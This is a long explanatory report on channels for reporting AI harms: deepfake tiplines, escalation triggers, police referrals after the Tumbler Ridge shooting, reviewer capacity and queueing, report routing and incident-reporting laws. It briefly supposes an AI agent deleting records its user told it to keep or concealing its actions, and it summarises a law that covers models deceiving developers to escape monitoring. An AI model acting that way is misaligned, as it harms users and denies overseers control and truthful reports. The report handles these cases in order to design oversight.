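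There is little public evidence on how much the unit handles or how fast. Raina wrote shortly after the 2024 election that it had reviewed "hundreds of unique audio and video files", but gave no turnaround time. Later figures are hard to find. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the reports reach families before a video has finished spreading, which is the main thing to know about such a tipline.

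### What experts add, and where they stop

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups send it suspicious recordings, and it finds forensic experts to analyse them. By early 2024 it had about 40 experts in 15 teams, some specialising in audio, video or images and others in local context, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

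Those teams could not take every case. In a pilot they analysed dozens of clips and chose six high-impact cases for deeper investigation, four of which involved audio. They give priority to people with little access to detection tools, so a small newsroom in Pakistan has a better chance of getting help than the New York Times. Unlike the Indian unit's trigger, theirs depends on how much a case matters and whether the person asking could get an answer elsewhere.

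Evidence often reaches the experts in poor condition. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that social networks and messaging apps compress files and strip out data, and that some of the force's experts did not take on cases where the quality was too low for reliable results. One was a blurry video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. In another case, the experts received an alleged WhatsApp conversation by the former Bolivian president Evo Morales that somebody had played on one device and recorded on another. An escalation rule should therefore require the reviewer to ask for the earliest copy before an expert spends time on the file. If no better copy is available, the honest answer may be "we can't tell", and the sender should get it quickly.

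A case from Georgia shows why a detection tool's result shouldn't be treated as final. A video used as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters was flagged as AI. The experts found that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle drawn around a key area, which were ordinary edits meant to direct attention rather than deceive. Sending the tool's result straight to the court could have discredited a real recording.

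In another Georgian case, the reviewer's question mattered as much as the tool. In a leaked call, a senior churchman, Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for the protests. Fact-checkers asked both whether AI had made the recording and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. A recording of a human impersonator would contain no trace of AI, so finding none would not have shown that the speaker was Yurashvili.

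Experts can compare the voice in a recording with authentic samples. For a recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team also made an AI clone of his voice and compared it with the file. For the Morales recording, a linguist who spoke native Spanish found speech rhythms and grammar that helped confirm it was real. These methods take time and need plenty of genuine speech, which exists for presidents but often not for a village official. They also need someone who knows the language, and experts who didn't had to rely on the tools alone.

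Sometimes an expert can't or won't view the material. A human rights group submitted footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools' output instead. Several tools gave consistent results, which Wojciak and anlen call fortunate. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the tools tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody should have to watch such material, because it can harm reviewers, but the rule can provide for a suitably trained volunteer, or for an expert who examines only the sound or a few selected frames. If no person has seen the footage, the reply should state that.

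These cases show that experts often help by noticing that a detection tool has tested for the wrong thing. Because the cases were selected and are hard, they can't show how often such tools fail.

### Draft triggers for an AI developer

A developer's reviewers deal mostly with conversations and can see records that no outside channel has, but the same five parts apply. The triggers and deadlines below are a proposal open to challenge, since no published test shows which ones work best.

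| Subject | Trigger | Specialist | Evidence | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Someone may be in danger now, or the chatbot encouraged self-harm or described a method | Clinician with crisis training | Whole conversation, country, how to reach the reporter | 15 minutes if someone may be in danger, otherwise the same day | On-call safety lead |
| Weapons | The chatbot gave production steps for a named pathogen, toxin or explosive | Vetted biologist, chemist or explosives expert | Link to the original conversation, with restricted access | 4 hours | A third expert; the answer counts as dangerous until then |
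| Child safety | Any sexual content involving a child, or signs of grooming | Child-protection staff | Location of the material in the developer's records, with no new copies | At once | Child-safety lead, within the law |
| A model acting against instructions | An AI agent did something its user had forbidden, or concealed what it did | Engineer who can read the agent's logs | Instructions, permissions and a log of every action | 1 hour if the agent is still running | The person who can pause the system |

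The self-harm row combines two jobs. The clinician judges whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and someone else finds help for the person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes ChatGPT offering local crisis resources to users in distress. The company may notify a teenager's parents if trained reviewers also see signs of acute distress. It has a separate rule for calling the police, which applies to people who may hurt someone else.

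When a report contains weapons instructions, the reviewer shouldn't try to find out whether they work. Asking the chatbot for more detail, for instance, would produce more dangerous text that the reviewer can't assess. Some reports passed to an expert will contain only textbook chemistry, which a chemist can clear in a minute.

Staff have the least room for judgement in child safety reports, because US companies have to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. Staff mainly need to recognise the material and leave it where it is.

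The last row is the newest problem. Suppose a small business tells an AI agent to tidy its customer database and not to delete anything, and the agent deletes 400 records. Nobody can tell from the owner's report whether the agent misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it as it worked, or ignored it. The trigger is therefore based only on what the agent did, and an engineer with the logs works out why. If the agent is still running, someone should pause it before anyone investigates.

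### Tumbler Ridge

The hardest decision is whether to pass a report to the police, because doing so exposes a user's private conversations to people who can arrest that user. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025. Its automated system had flagged a British Columbia teenager's ChatGPT account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", The Associated Press reported. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI closed the account.

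On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a time in the same conversation. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

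That second account is one of the best arguments for calling the police. A ban protects the company's service, but it doesn't make the user less dangerous, and in this case it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. Police can also find out things a developer can't, such as whether the person owns a gun. Solomon said Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", as Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports.

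Victims' families and the province of British Columbia argue that OpenAI also had a legal duty to warn. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the same California federal court by late September. The province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a psychotherapist's patient had killed a woman. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge what the patient means, while a developer has hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

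One objection to requiring companies to report users to the police is the effect on other users. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a duty to report what people type in private would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. If the threshold is too low, people who have done nothing could face police investigations or worse, since a novelist or a frightened spouse may use much the same words as somebody planning an attack. Geist adds that the duty would presumably also cover emails, text messages and documents stored online, because companies handle those too.

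False alarms build up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of them and about 50,000 other users (one in 10,000). Human reviewers then refer 80% of the real cases and 1% of the others to the police. Of the 572 people referred, 72 are planning an attack, or about one in eight. If the reviewers lower their threshold and refer 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others, they report nine more people who are planning an attack and 2,000 more who are not.

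If a referral leads to a polite visit, many people would accept that trade to prevent nine attacks. The trade looks much worse if police arrive with guns drawn, and the developer can't control which happens.

OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. The FBI passed the report to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI has cited the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

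The lawyer's complaint points to a fault that a good rule would prevent, whether or not the accused is guilty. A message that looks like a plan on its own can look like fiction or a response to the chatbot's suggestion when read in context. The police should therefore receive both sides of the relevant exchange.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not publish how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The referrals could have been well chosen, or many could have been false alarms. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing outcomes.

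In hindsight, the decision whether to call the police about the account that preceded the Tumbler Ridge massacre looks easier than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts the company closed in the same month whose owners never hurt anyone. If there were five, it should plainly have called the police about all six, but if there were 5,000, the decision is much less obvious. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. If OpenAI published the totals, they would be more useful than almost anything else for setting a threshold.

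The number of similar accounts does not affect who should have made the decision. Lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation that Sam Altman and the head of global affairs approve such referrals. No court has tested these claims. On 5 December, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the chats made public. The chats should show what the user wrote, but not how OpenAI's staff assessed it.

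Even if the allegations prove false, a developer should rule out that arrangement in writing. People who are responsible for the company's reputation have a reason to avoid a referral that would reveal how closely it reads its users' chats, and after a scandal they have a reason to make too many referrals. A trained threat assessor should make the decision. Any senior manager allowed to overrule the assessor should have to record and sign the reason for doing so before the deadline.

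A company could also have outside experts assess reports. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts judge whether a flagged conversation warrants a call to the police, according to CIPPIC, an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa. This would take the decision away from a company with a stake in it, and the experts would know the local context. However, more people would see private chats, including those of users who turn out to be harmless, and an expert would have to be on duty at night.

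Developers can also act without calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps do less damage than a police referral if the suspicion is wrong. But whenever a developer takes one, someone should also consider what the user may do next, and a ban for planning violence should never close the case by itself. If the user comes back with a new account, or a relative reports that the user has bought a gun, the report should go straight back to the assessor with the old file attached.

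## Capacity, backlogs and response times

The on-call pharmacist's four-hour deadline does little good if the mother's report has sat unread for a week. Whether a team can meet its deadlines depends on how many reports arrive, how long each takes and how many people are working.

### How many reviewers a channel needs

Suppose a channel receives 2,000 reports a day. Software filters out 66% of them, the share of messages in the 2021 Indian tipline sample that never got a true or false rating. Half of the remaining 680 concern known problems and get an automatic reply. People read the other 340, which takes 85 hours a day at 15 minutes per report.

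A reviewer on an eight-hour shift might spend six hours on reports and the rest on breaks, training and meetings. Fifteen reviewers can then do 90 hours of review a day, five more than the reports require.

Utilisation is the arriving work divided by the capacity to do it, here 85/90, or 94%. That leaves almost no room for error. If the average report takes 16 minutes instead of 15, the day's work comes to nearly 91 hours and the backlog grows every day. The backlog also grows if somebody spends ten seconds checking each of the 2,000 reports for signs of danger, because that adds five and a half hours.

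The channel also has to employ more than 15 people, because reports arrive at weekends too. Keeping 15 reviewers on duty every day takes 21 people working five days a week, plus cover for holidays and illness. Night cover is expensive for the number of reports it handles. To meet a 15-minute deadline for people in danger, a clinician must always be on duty. That takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or more than four full-time jobs, even if few such reports arrive.

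### Why waits grow before the team is full

Little's law connects the backlog to the time reports take:

backlog = arrival rate × average time in the system

If 340 reports a day reach the reviewers and take an average of two days from arrival to completion, about 680 are open at any moment. A manager who counts 1,700 open reports at the same arrival rate can use this relationship, known as Little's law, to estimate that reports take about five days on average, without tracking individual reports. Both calculations hold only while the backlog is fairly steady.

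Reports have to wait even when the team has spare capacity, because they arrive in clusters and some take much longer than others. In the simplest queue, one reviewer handles reports that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If *u* is utilisation, the average wait before the reviewer opens a report is:

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average handling time

| Utilisation | *u* / (1 − *u*) | Average wait if a report takes 15 minutes |
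|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 94.4% | 17 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | about 25 hours |

A reviewer who is busy half the time soon catches up after a cluster of reports, but one who is busy 99% of the time usually gets the next cluster before finishing the last. The hours in the table are working hours, so the 25 hours in the bottom row would take more than four six-hour days.

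Reports wait much less if fifteen reviewers share one queue than if each has a separate list. At 94.4% utilisation, the average wait with separate lists is 4 hours 15 minutes. With a shared queue, it falls to about 14 minutes, according to Erlang C, the standard formula for queues of this kind, because a report waits only when all fifteen reviewers are busy.

However, sharing a queue works only if any reviewer can take any report. If only one person on the team reads Hindi and is as busy as the others, the mother's report still waits more than four hours. A team should calculate utilisation separately for each language and specialism, because one reviewer can be badly overloaded even when the team's overall utilisation is manageable.

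### Five busy days

If the number of reports doubles for five days, perhaps because a television programme has shown a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, the work rises to 170 hours a day. Fifteen reviewers finish 90 hours of it, so the backlog grows by 80 hours a day and reaches 400 hours after five days. When demand returns to normal, the team has five spare hours a day, so the backlog takes 80 days to clear.

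With 20 reviewers, capacity is 120 hours a day. The backlog reaches only 250 hours, and the team clears it in about seven days with 35 spare hours a day. Increasing staff by a third shortens the recovery by more than 90%.

A cheaper option is for the team of 15 to borrow five reviewers when the surge ends and send them back once the backlog is cleared. With them, the team also has 35 spare hours a day and clears its 400-hour backlog in less than 12 days. This works only if the borrowed reviewers already know the job, so the channel would have to train them in advance.

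A report that joins the end of the queue on the fifth evening waits more than four days with 15 reviewers and about two days with 20. If urgent reports make up a tenth of the work, they take 17 hours of work even on the busiest day, and the team can do them first. Only the other reports are then delayed, including any urgent ones that the filter missed.

Some surges in reports last for years. Malaysia's communications regulator received 917 complaints about deepfakes in 2024, 3,612 in 2025 and 7,967 by 15 June 2026, according to Bernama's *Over 11,600 Deepfake Content Taken Down Since 2024* (2026). Complaints per day rose roughly nineteenfold, from about 2.5 in 2024 to 48 in 2026. A deputy minister cited a more than eightfold increase, which is lower because it compares all of 2024 with less than half of 2026. More deepfakes, more public awareness or both could explain the rise.

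The regulator has had more than 11,600 items taken down since 2024, so it is evidently still coping, though the minister gave no figure for how long removals took. Borrowed staff would help little with growth like that. The team of 15 reaches full capacity when its work grows by 6%, and beyond that it needs permanent staff, a better filter or a narrower remit.

### How long fact-checkers take

Shahi and Hale report that fact-checkers in the 2021 Indian sample took an average of 2.92 days from first receiving a claim to publishing a fact-check. The fact-checkers finished about 94% of claims within four days, but some took weeks. The averages by language were 2.15 days for 271 claims in English, 2.98 days for 199 in Hindi and 3.2 days for 110 in Telugu, which imply a slightly lower overall average of about 2.6 days.

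That discrepancy is only about seven hours. A bigger problem is that the average excludes messages nobody processed, so the typical sender may have waited longer or received no answer.

Some users sent reminders soon after submitting a claim. Someone has to sort each reminder, so slow responses add to the channel's workload.

Reports that need expert advice have to wait a second time. During the pandemic, a panel of health experts answered fact-checkers' questions within 24 to 48 hours, according to Meedan's *One year of running the WhatsApp End-to-End Fact-Checking project*. That is quick for a medical opinion on a new disease, but too slow for a parent deciding whether to give a child a pill.

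### How long platforms say they take

Social networks publish much shorter times. Snapchat users worldwide sent 22.1 million reports through the app between July and December 2025, and the company took 6.9 million actions in response, according to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026). The median time to take action was about one minute. For reports of child sexual exploitation, the median fell from about seven minutes to three. Snap credits better prioritisation and automation.

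The median response time covers only reports that led to action. Snap received 356,875 reports about self-harm and suicide and took 39,437 actions, also with a median of one minute. Snap gives no response time for reports that reviewers decided not to act on, some of which may have needed careful reading.

A median can also hide a long tail of slow cases. Snapchat gets about 120,000 reports a day. If every report took a minute, about 84 would be open at any moment, by Little's law. If 99% took a minute and the other 1% took a week, the median would still be one minute, but about 8,500 reports would be open. An AI reporting channel should therefore publish not only the median but also the time within which it finishes 90% of reports, and the number and age of those still open.

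Fast decisions can also be wrong. In the same six months, Snap reinstated 31,951 (about 7%) of the 471,892 accounts whose owners appealed against being locked out. For accounts locked over weapons, the figure was 16%. These figures exclude people who were wrongly locked out but never appealed.

TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the EU in the second half of 2025 and took a median of 3.05 hours to act on them, according to Social Media Today. It reviewed 88.7% of all user-flagged content within 24 hours.

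Snap promises organisations with trusted flagger status a response within 48 hours. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online-safety initiative, the company said that this limit is for complex cases in which it asks for more information, and that the median response time is much lower.

In November and December 2025, non-profits and public bodies ran an unannounced test of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by reporting suspected hate speech. The platforms kept their commitment to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). But every platform except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. Many of the errors seem to have happened because the testers, who were experts in hate speech, used the wrong reporting channel, and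 ordinary users surely make the same mistake.

A quick decision is of limited use if the reporter isn't told about it. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared independent audits of platforms under the Digital Services Act for 2024/25. In 43% of the audits, the auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the platform notified reporters of its decisions in time and told them how to challenge the outcome.

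### Two sets of books

To make platforms' figures comparable, the EU has required them since July 2025 to use a common template for their transparency reports. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The two sources should agree, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found very large differences between them. The table shows how many actions six platforms recorded in the second half of 2025 after notices from the public about illegal content.

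| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| X | 388,095 | none |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |

Snapchat's figures in the two sources differ by a factor of almost 600. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies prepare the sources through partly separate processes and interpret the rules differently in each. They also found that, according to X's database entries, staff handled nearly every item manually on the day it was posted, which they call implausible. Response times calculated from those entries would be very short but unreliable.

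These problems make rankings of platforms nearly useless. Comparing a platform's figures with its own earlier ones is safer, provided the platform hasn't changed how it counts.

### Ways to cope with overload

When reports arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, a team has to give something up. It had better choose what in advance.

| Measure | What the team gains | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
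| Limit on reports per user | Protection from floods by a few accounts | Later reports from its keenest contributors |
| Automatic answers | Reviewers' time on known problems | New harm in a report that looks familiar |
| Sampling | A workload it can choose | Problems that only one or two people report |
| Temporary severity threshold | Prompt review of the worst cases | Moderate harms, and serious ones with a wrongly low score |
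| Surge staff | More hours within days | Some accuracy and privacy, since newcomers read private chats |
| Pooled review with other organisations | Use of their spare hours | Local knowledge, and control over who sees the evidence |

Limiting the number of reports per user can exclude more useful reports than expected. In Shahi and Hale's sample, 59 of the 451 users sent more than one claim, and together they sent 189 of the 580 claims. A limit of one claim per user over the three months would have cut the work by about 22%, but it would have excluded 130 claims that fact-checkers had thought worth processing. A daily limit in the dozens would stop an automated flood of AI-written reports and hardly affect anyone else.

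Automatic answers are the least painful measure, but they may cover only a small share of requests. By November 2020, the ten tiplines in Meedan's project had served more than 600,000 users and sent more than 15,000 fact-checks, or about one for every 40 users. Many users may have wanted something else, such as a menu of recent articles. Even so, a bot is unlikely to handle the first surge of requests to a new channel, because it will have few past answers to reuse.

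Reading only a sample of reports works for common flaws but is dangerous for rare ones. If reviewers read a random quarter of the reports, they have a 99.7% chance of seeing a flaw that 20 people have reported, but only a 25% chance of seeing one that a single person has reported. A team can sample within a large group of matching reports, but it should read every report that doesn't match a known problem.

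A temporary threshold would prevent a backlog over the five busy days only if it excluded reports that account for 80 of each day's 170 hours of work, or 47%. If the team plans to return to the excluded reports later, it will still have 400 hours of work to clear, and the threshold will only have made the less serious cases wait. If the team closes them unread, it should tell the people who sent them. The threshold also needs an end date, because otherwise a team that is always behind will find a reason to keep it.

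Pooling helps most when partners are busy at different times. The Indian tiplines belonged to a consortium of six fact-checking organisations. No user in the sample had sent claims to more than one of them, but some claims came up in several languages and regions, so sharing finished fact-checks could save work. Sharing staff might have helped less, because claims peaked in mid-April 2021, when the elections coincided with India's second wave of COVID-19, and every partner was probably busy at once.

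The team of 15 could sensibly answer known problems automatically, handle urgent reports first and call in trained reserves as soon as the backlog passes two days' work. It should turn to a threshold or sampling next. Closing the channel altogether, as curl did with its own for July 2026, would be hard to justify because people in danger use it.

### Reviewers' mental health

Reviewers read about suicide, abuse and violence all day, and reporters sometimes attack them personally. Repeated exposure to other people's suffering can cause lasting distress, which psychologists call vicarious trauma. Meedan's tipline software covers potentially explicit images so that fact-checkers can decide whether to look. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* calls for similar protection against distressing audio, video and text in all the languages fact-checkers work in.

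Text is the most important material in chatbot reports, and reviewers cannot blur a conversation in which a teenager plans a suicide the way they can blur an image. A short, neutral summary at the top of the report would at least warn the reviewer and let a colleague take the case.

Better filters can make reviewers' work harder to bear, because disturbing reports become a larger share of what they read. Suppose 34 of the day's 2,000 reports are deeply disturbing. If reviewers read everything, about one report in 59 is disturbing. If software first removes the spam and duplicates, leaving 340 reports that include the same 34, the share rises to one in ten.

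Managers therefore need to include time away from this material in the staffing calculation. If five of the 15 reviewers handle the worst cases and spend only four hours a day on reports, capacity falls from 90 hours to 80, below the 85 hours of work arriving. Two more reviewers would bring it to 92. Without them, the backlog grows. The obvious way to shrink it is to cancel the protective breaks, but the gain in capacity may not last, because reviewers who burn out and leave take their training with them.

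### Fewer people and less money

Large platforms have been cutting their content moderation staff. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. Social Media Today also found that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. Meta has outlined plans to replace moderators with AI systems.

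Automation may make up for some of the lost staff, but user reports have to find whatever the software misses, which may be a lot. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, which would mean that the software missed nearly half of what it should have caught. TikTok reported 94%, though the companies may not measure recall in the same way.

Fact-checkers are exposed to cuts in a different way, because platforms have paid for much of their work. WhatsApp and Facebook worked with Meedan on the 2020 tiplines, and Facebook supported the advertising that brought people to them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US programme of paying outside organisations to fact-check posts. An organisation that loses such a contract may have to cut the staff who also answer its tipline.

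A funding cut can severely affect a busy tipline. If the team of 15 loses a fifth of its funding and three reviewers with it, capacity drops to 72 hours a day against 85 hours of work, and the backlog grows by 52 reports a day. After a month it is about as large as the one left by the five busy days, and it keeps growing. There is little public data on how much longer people have waited for answers from fact-checkers since 2025, partly because few tiplines publish their staffing and response times together.

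After staff cuts, a queue can shrink even if the team isn't coping. If the advertising budget is also cut, fewer people learn that the tipline exists and fewer reports arrive. The remaining staff may even answer faster than before, while more false claims circulate unreported.

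## Sending reports to those who can act and finding patterns in them

The chatbot will keep giving parents adult doses for their children until somebody changes it, however fast a team works through its queue of reports. The developer's reviewers can take the mother's report straight to an engineer, but a charity that receives the same report has to find the right company, persuade it to act and check the result.

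### What can change after a report

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Effect on the wrong dose | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The company that runs the service | None, since the mother did nothing wrong | A banned user can open another account |
| Remove material | The platform that hosts it | Takes down the fake video of the doctor | Copies in private chats |
| Change a filter | The developer, or a company that uses its model | Sends parents to a pharmacist instead of naming a dose | Questions the filter fails to recognise |
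| Retrain the model | The developer | Corrects the dose itself | Possible new errors elsewhere |
| Warn the public | Anyone with an audience | Tells parents not to rely on the chatbot for doses | Parents who miss the warning |

The developer could add a filter within days and retrain the model later, but the filter would also block correct dosing information that parents need.

Someone then has to check that the fix worked. The researcher who got 30 wrong answers to 100 questions in Hindi could ask the same questions again. If all 100 answers are now right, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a chatbot that errs 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions correctly. A thousand correct answers would bring that limit down to 0.3%. The researcher should include new questions, in case the developer fixed only the answers in the report.

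This kind of checking requires the two sides to stay in touch. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends that outside evaluators be able to work with the developer while it reproduces and fixes a flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to that.

### Banned users and removed images

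ElevenLabs banned users after referrals from India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The bans stop those users from making more fakes with the same accounts but don't affect clips already in family WhatsApp groups, so the unit's published findings are still needed. It is hard to say how many fakes the referrals prevented without a count of the bans and of the users who came back.

The CyberTipline's results are easier to measure. In 2025 NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about abuse images, other exploitative images of identified victims, and predatory text or personal details about them. Staff track each case and keep sending notices until the platform deals with it. Platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove images and videos.

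That average could hide some very slow cases, as a median can. NCMEC separately lists notices that lead to no removal. After one platform removes an image, someone can still upload it to another, so NCMEC shares more than 12.1 million hashes with companies that choose to scan for known files.

NCMEC also has to find the right police force. In 2025, 77% of reports involved users outside the United States and 14% had an unknown origin. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, and its case-management tool is available in eight languages, including Hindi. Nobody could tell which state was involved in 153,000 reports about users in the United States. NCMEC makes such reports available to federal agencies because it can't choose a local force.

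### One fault in several products

Suppose the researcher tries the Hindi questions on five chatbots and three give adult doses. Two of the three may run on the same model, and the third may have been trained on similar data. Reporting the problem to only one company would leave users of the other products at risk.

Software security already has organisations that send reports to those who can act on them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one, the university's CERT Coordination Center. Its experts review a report and, if it warrants wider action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a standard identification number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's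 AI security response team, says that people who find a problem in one model are "not looking across all the vendors".

This process works better for reports of a flaw in code than for reports of a wrong dose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that companies can patch security flaws, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model. A coordinator handling the dosing error would need a pharmacist as well as an engineer. The coordinator could ask all five chatbots the same questions, send each developer its own results, and repeat the test after the fixes.

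### FLARE-AI's recipient lists

FLARE-AI is meant to find the affected organisations automatically. Its form produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that puts each piece of information under a standard label, such as the affected system or the severity. A computer can use the labels to link the report to other records about the same model. The software can also convert a report into the format a recipient already uses, so an incident database and a security team don't have to adopt the same categories.

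The labels determine the list of suggested recipients. According to Longpre and colleagues, naming a model adds its developer, reporting a security vulnerability adds the CERT Coordination Center, and reporting harm that has already happened adds incident databases. The type of impact can direct the report to a team inside a company, such as privacy or user support, and the country can direct it to the staff who handle local law. The reporter can change the list before sending the report.

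The list of recipients depends on the information in the report. If the mother names only one chatbot, the software can't identify a rival chatbot that makes the same mistake. The rival's developer will learn of the mistake only if someone adds the developer to the list or a recipient forwards the report.

The system is designed to let a reporter choose from dozens of recipients and reach them through direct connections and official email addresses. When Zhu and colleagues launched it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few of them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file the reporter could download. Carnegie Mellon University names the CERT Coordination Center's reporting platform as one of the connections. It is unclear how many more organisations have joined since July, so a company may not receive a report even if the reporter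 selects it.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, presented another sharing project a month later, in August 2026. The project, SAFE, is a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). If SAFE and FLARE-AI can't exchange reports, researchers will again have to send the same report twice.

### Sharing a flaw before the fix

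Every extra recipient is another organisation that could leak the flaw. Suppose each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before developers have fixed it. With twelve recipients, the risk of at least one leak is about 22%. If only three of the twelve run affected models, sending the details to just those three lowers the risk to about 6%.

A central store of reports would also be a tempting target. FLARE-AI avoids creating one by default, but recipients still store their own copies, so some risk remains.

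Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because attackers may find it on their own while other affected developers are unaware of it. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets out a compromise in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026). It generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability. If other systems may be affected, Transluce may tell their developers too. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making a dangerous weapon.

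Transluce handles behavioural flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, case by case. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it soon, and whether secrecy would protect the public. By that standard, a warning that a chatbot gives wrong doses in Hindi should go out as soon as someone has confirmed the error, because it would help parents a great deal and give attackers almost nothing. But the working prompt for a universal biological weapons jailbreak should go only to the developers who need to fix it.

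### What the law requires

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents or removing harmful material.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
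| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | A valid request about an intimate image published without consent | 48 hours to remove it |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a narrow set of events to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In an emergency, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

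The office must also give the public a way to report such incidents. Under the law, it "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, so it could comply without reading any public reports. This discretion keeps a small office from being overwhelmed by complaints, but the office could then miss incidents that a developer has overlooked or concealed. It could limit the work by checking every public report for immediate danger and reading a random sample of the rest in full.

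Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which contains the serious-incident rules for high-risk systems, was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies only to providers of those systems, so it will probably have little effect until those duties begin.

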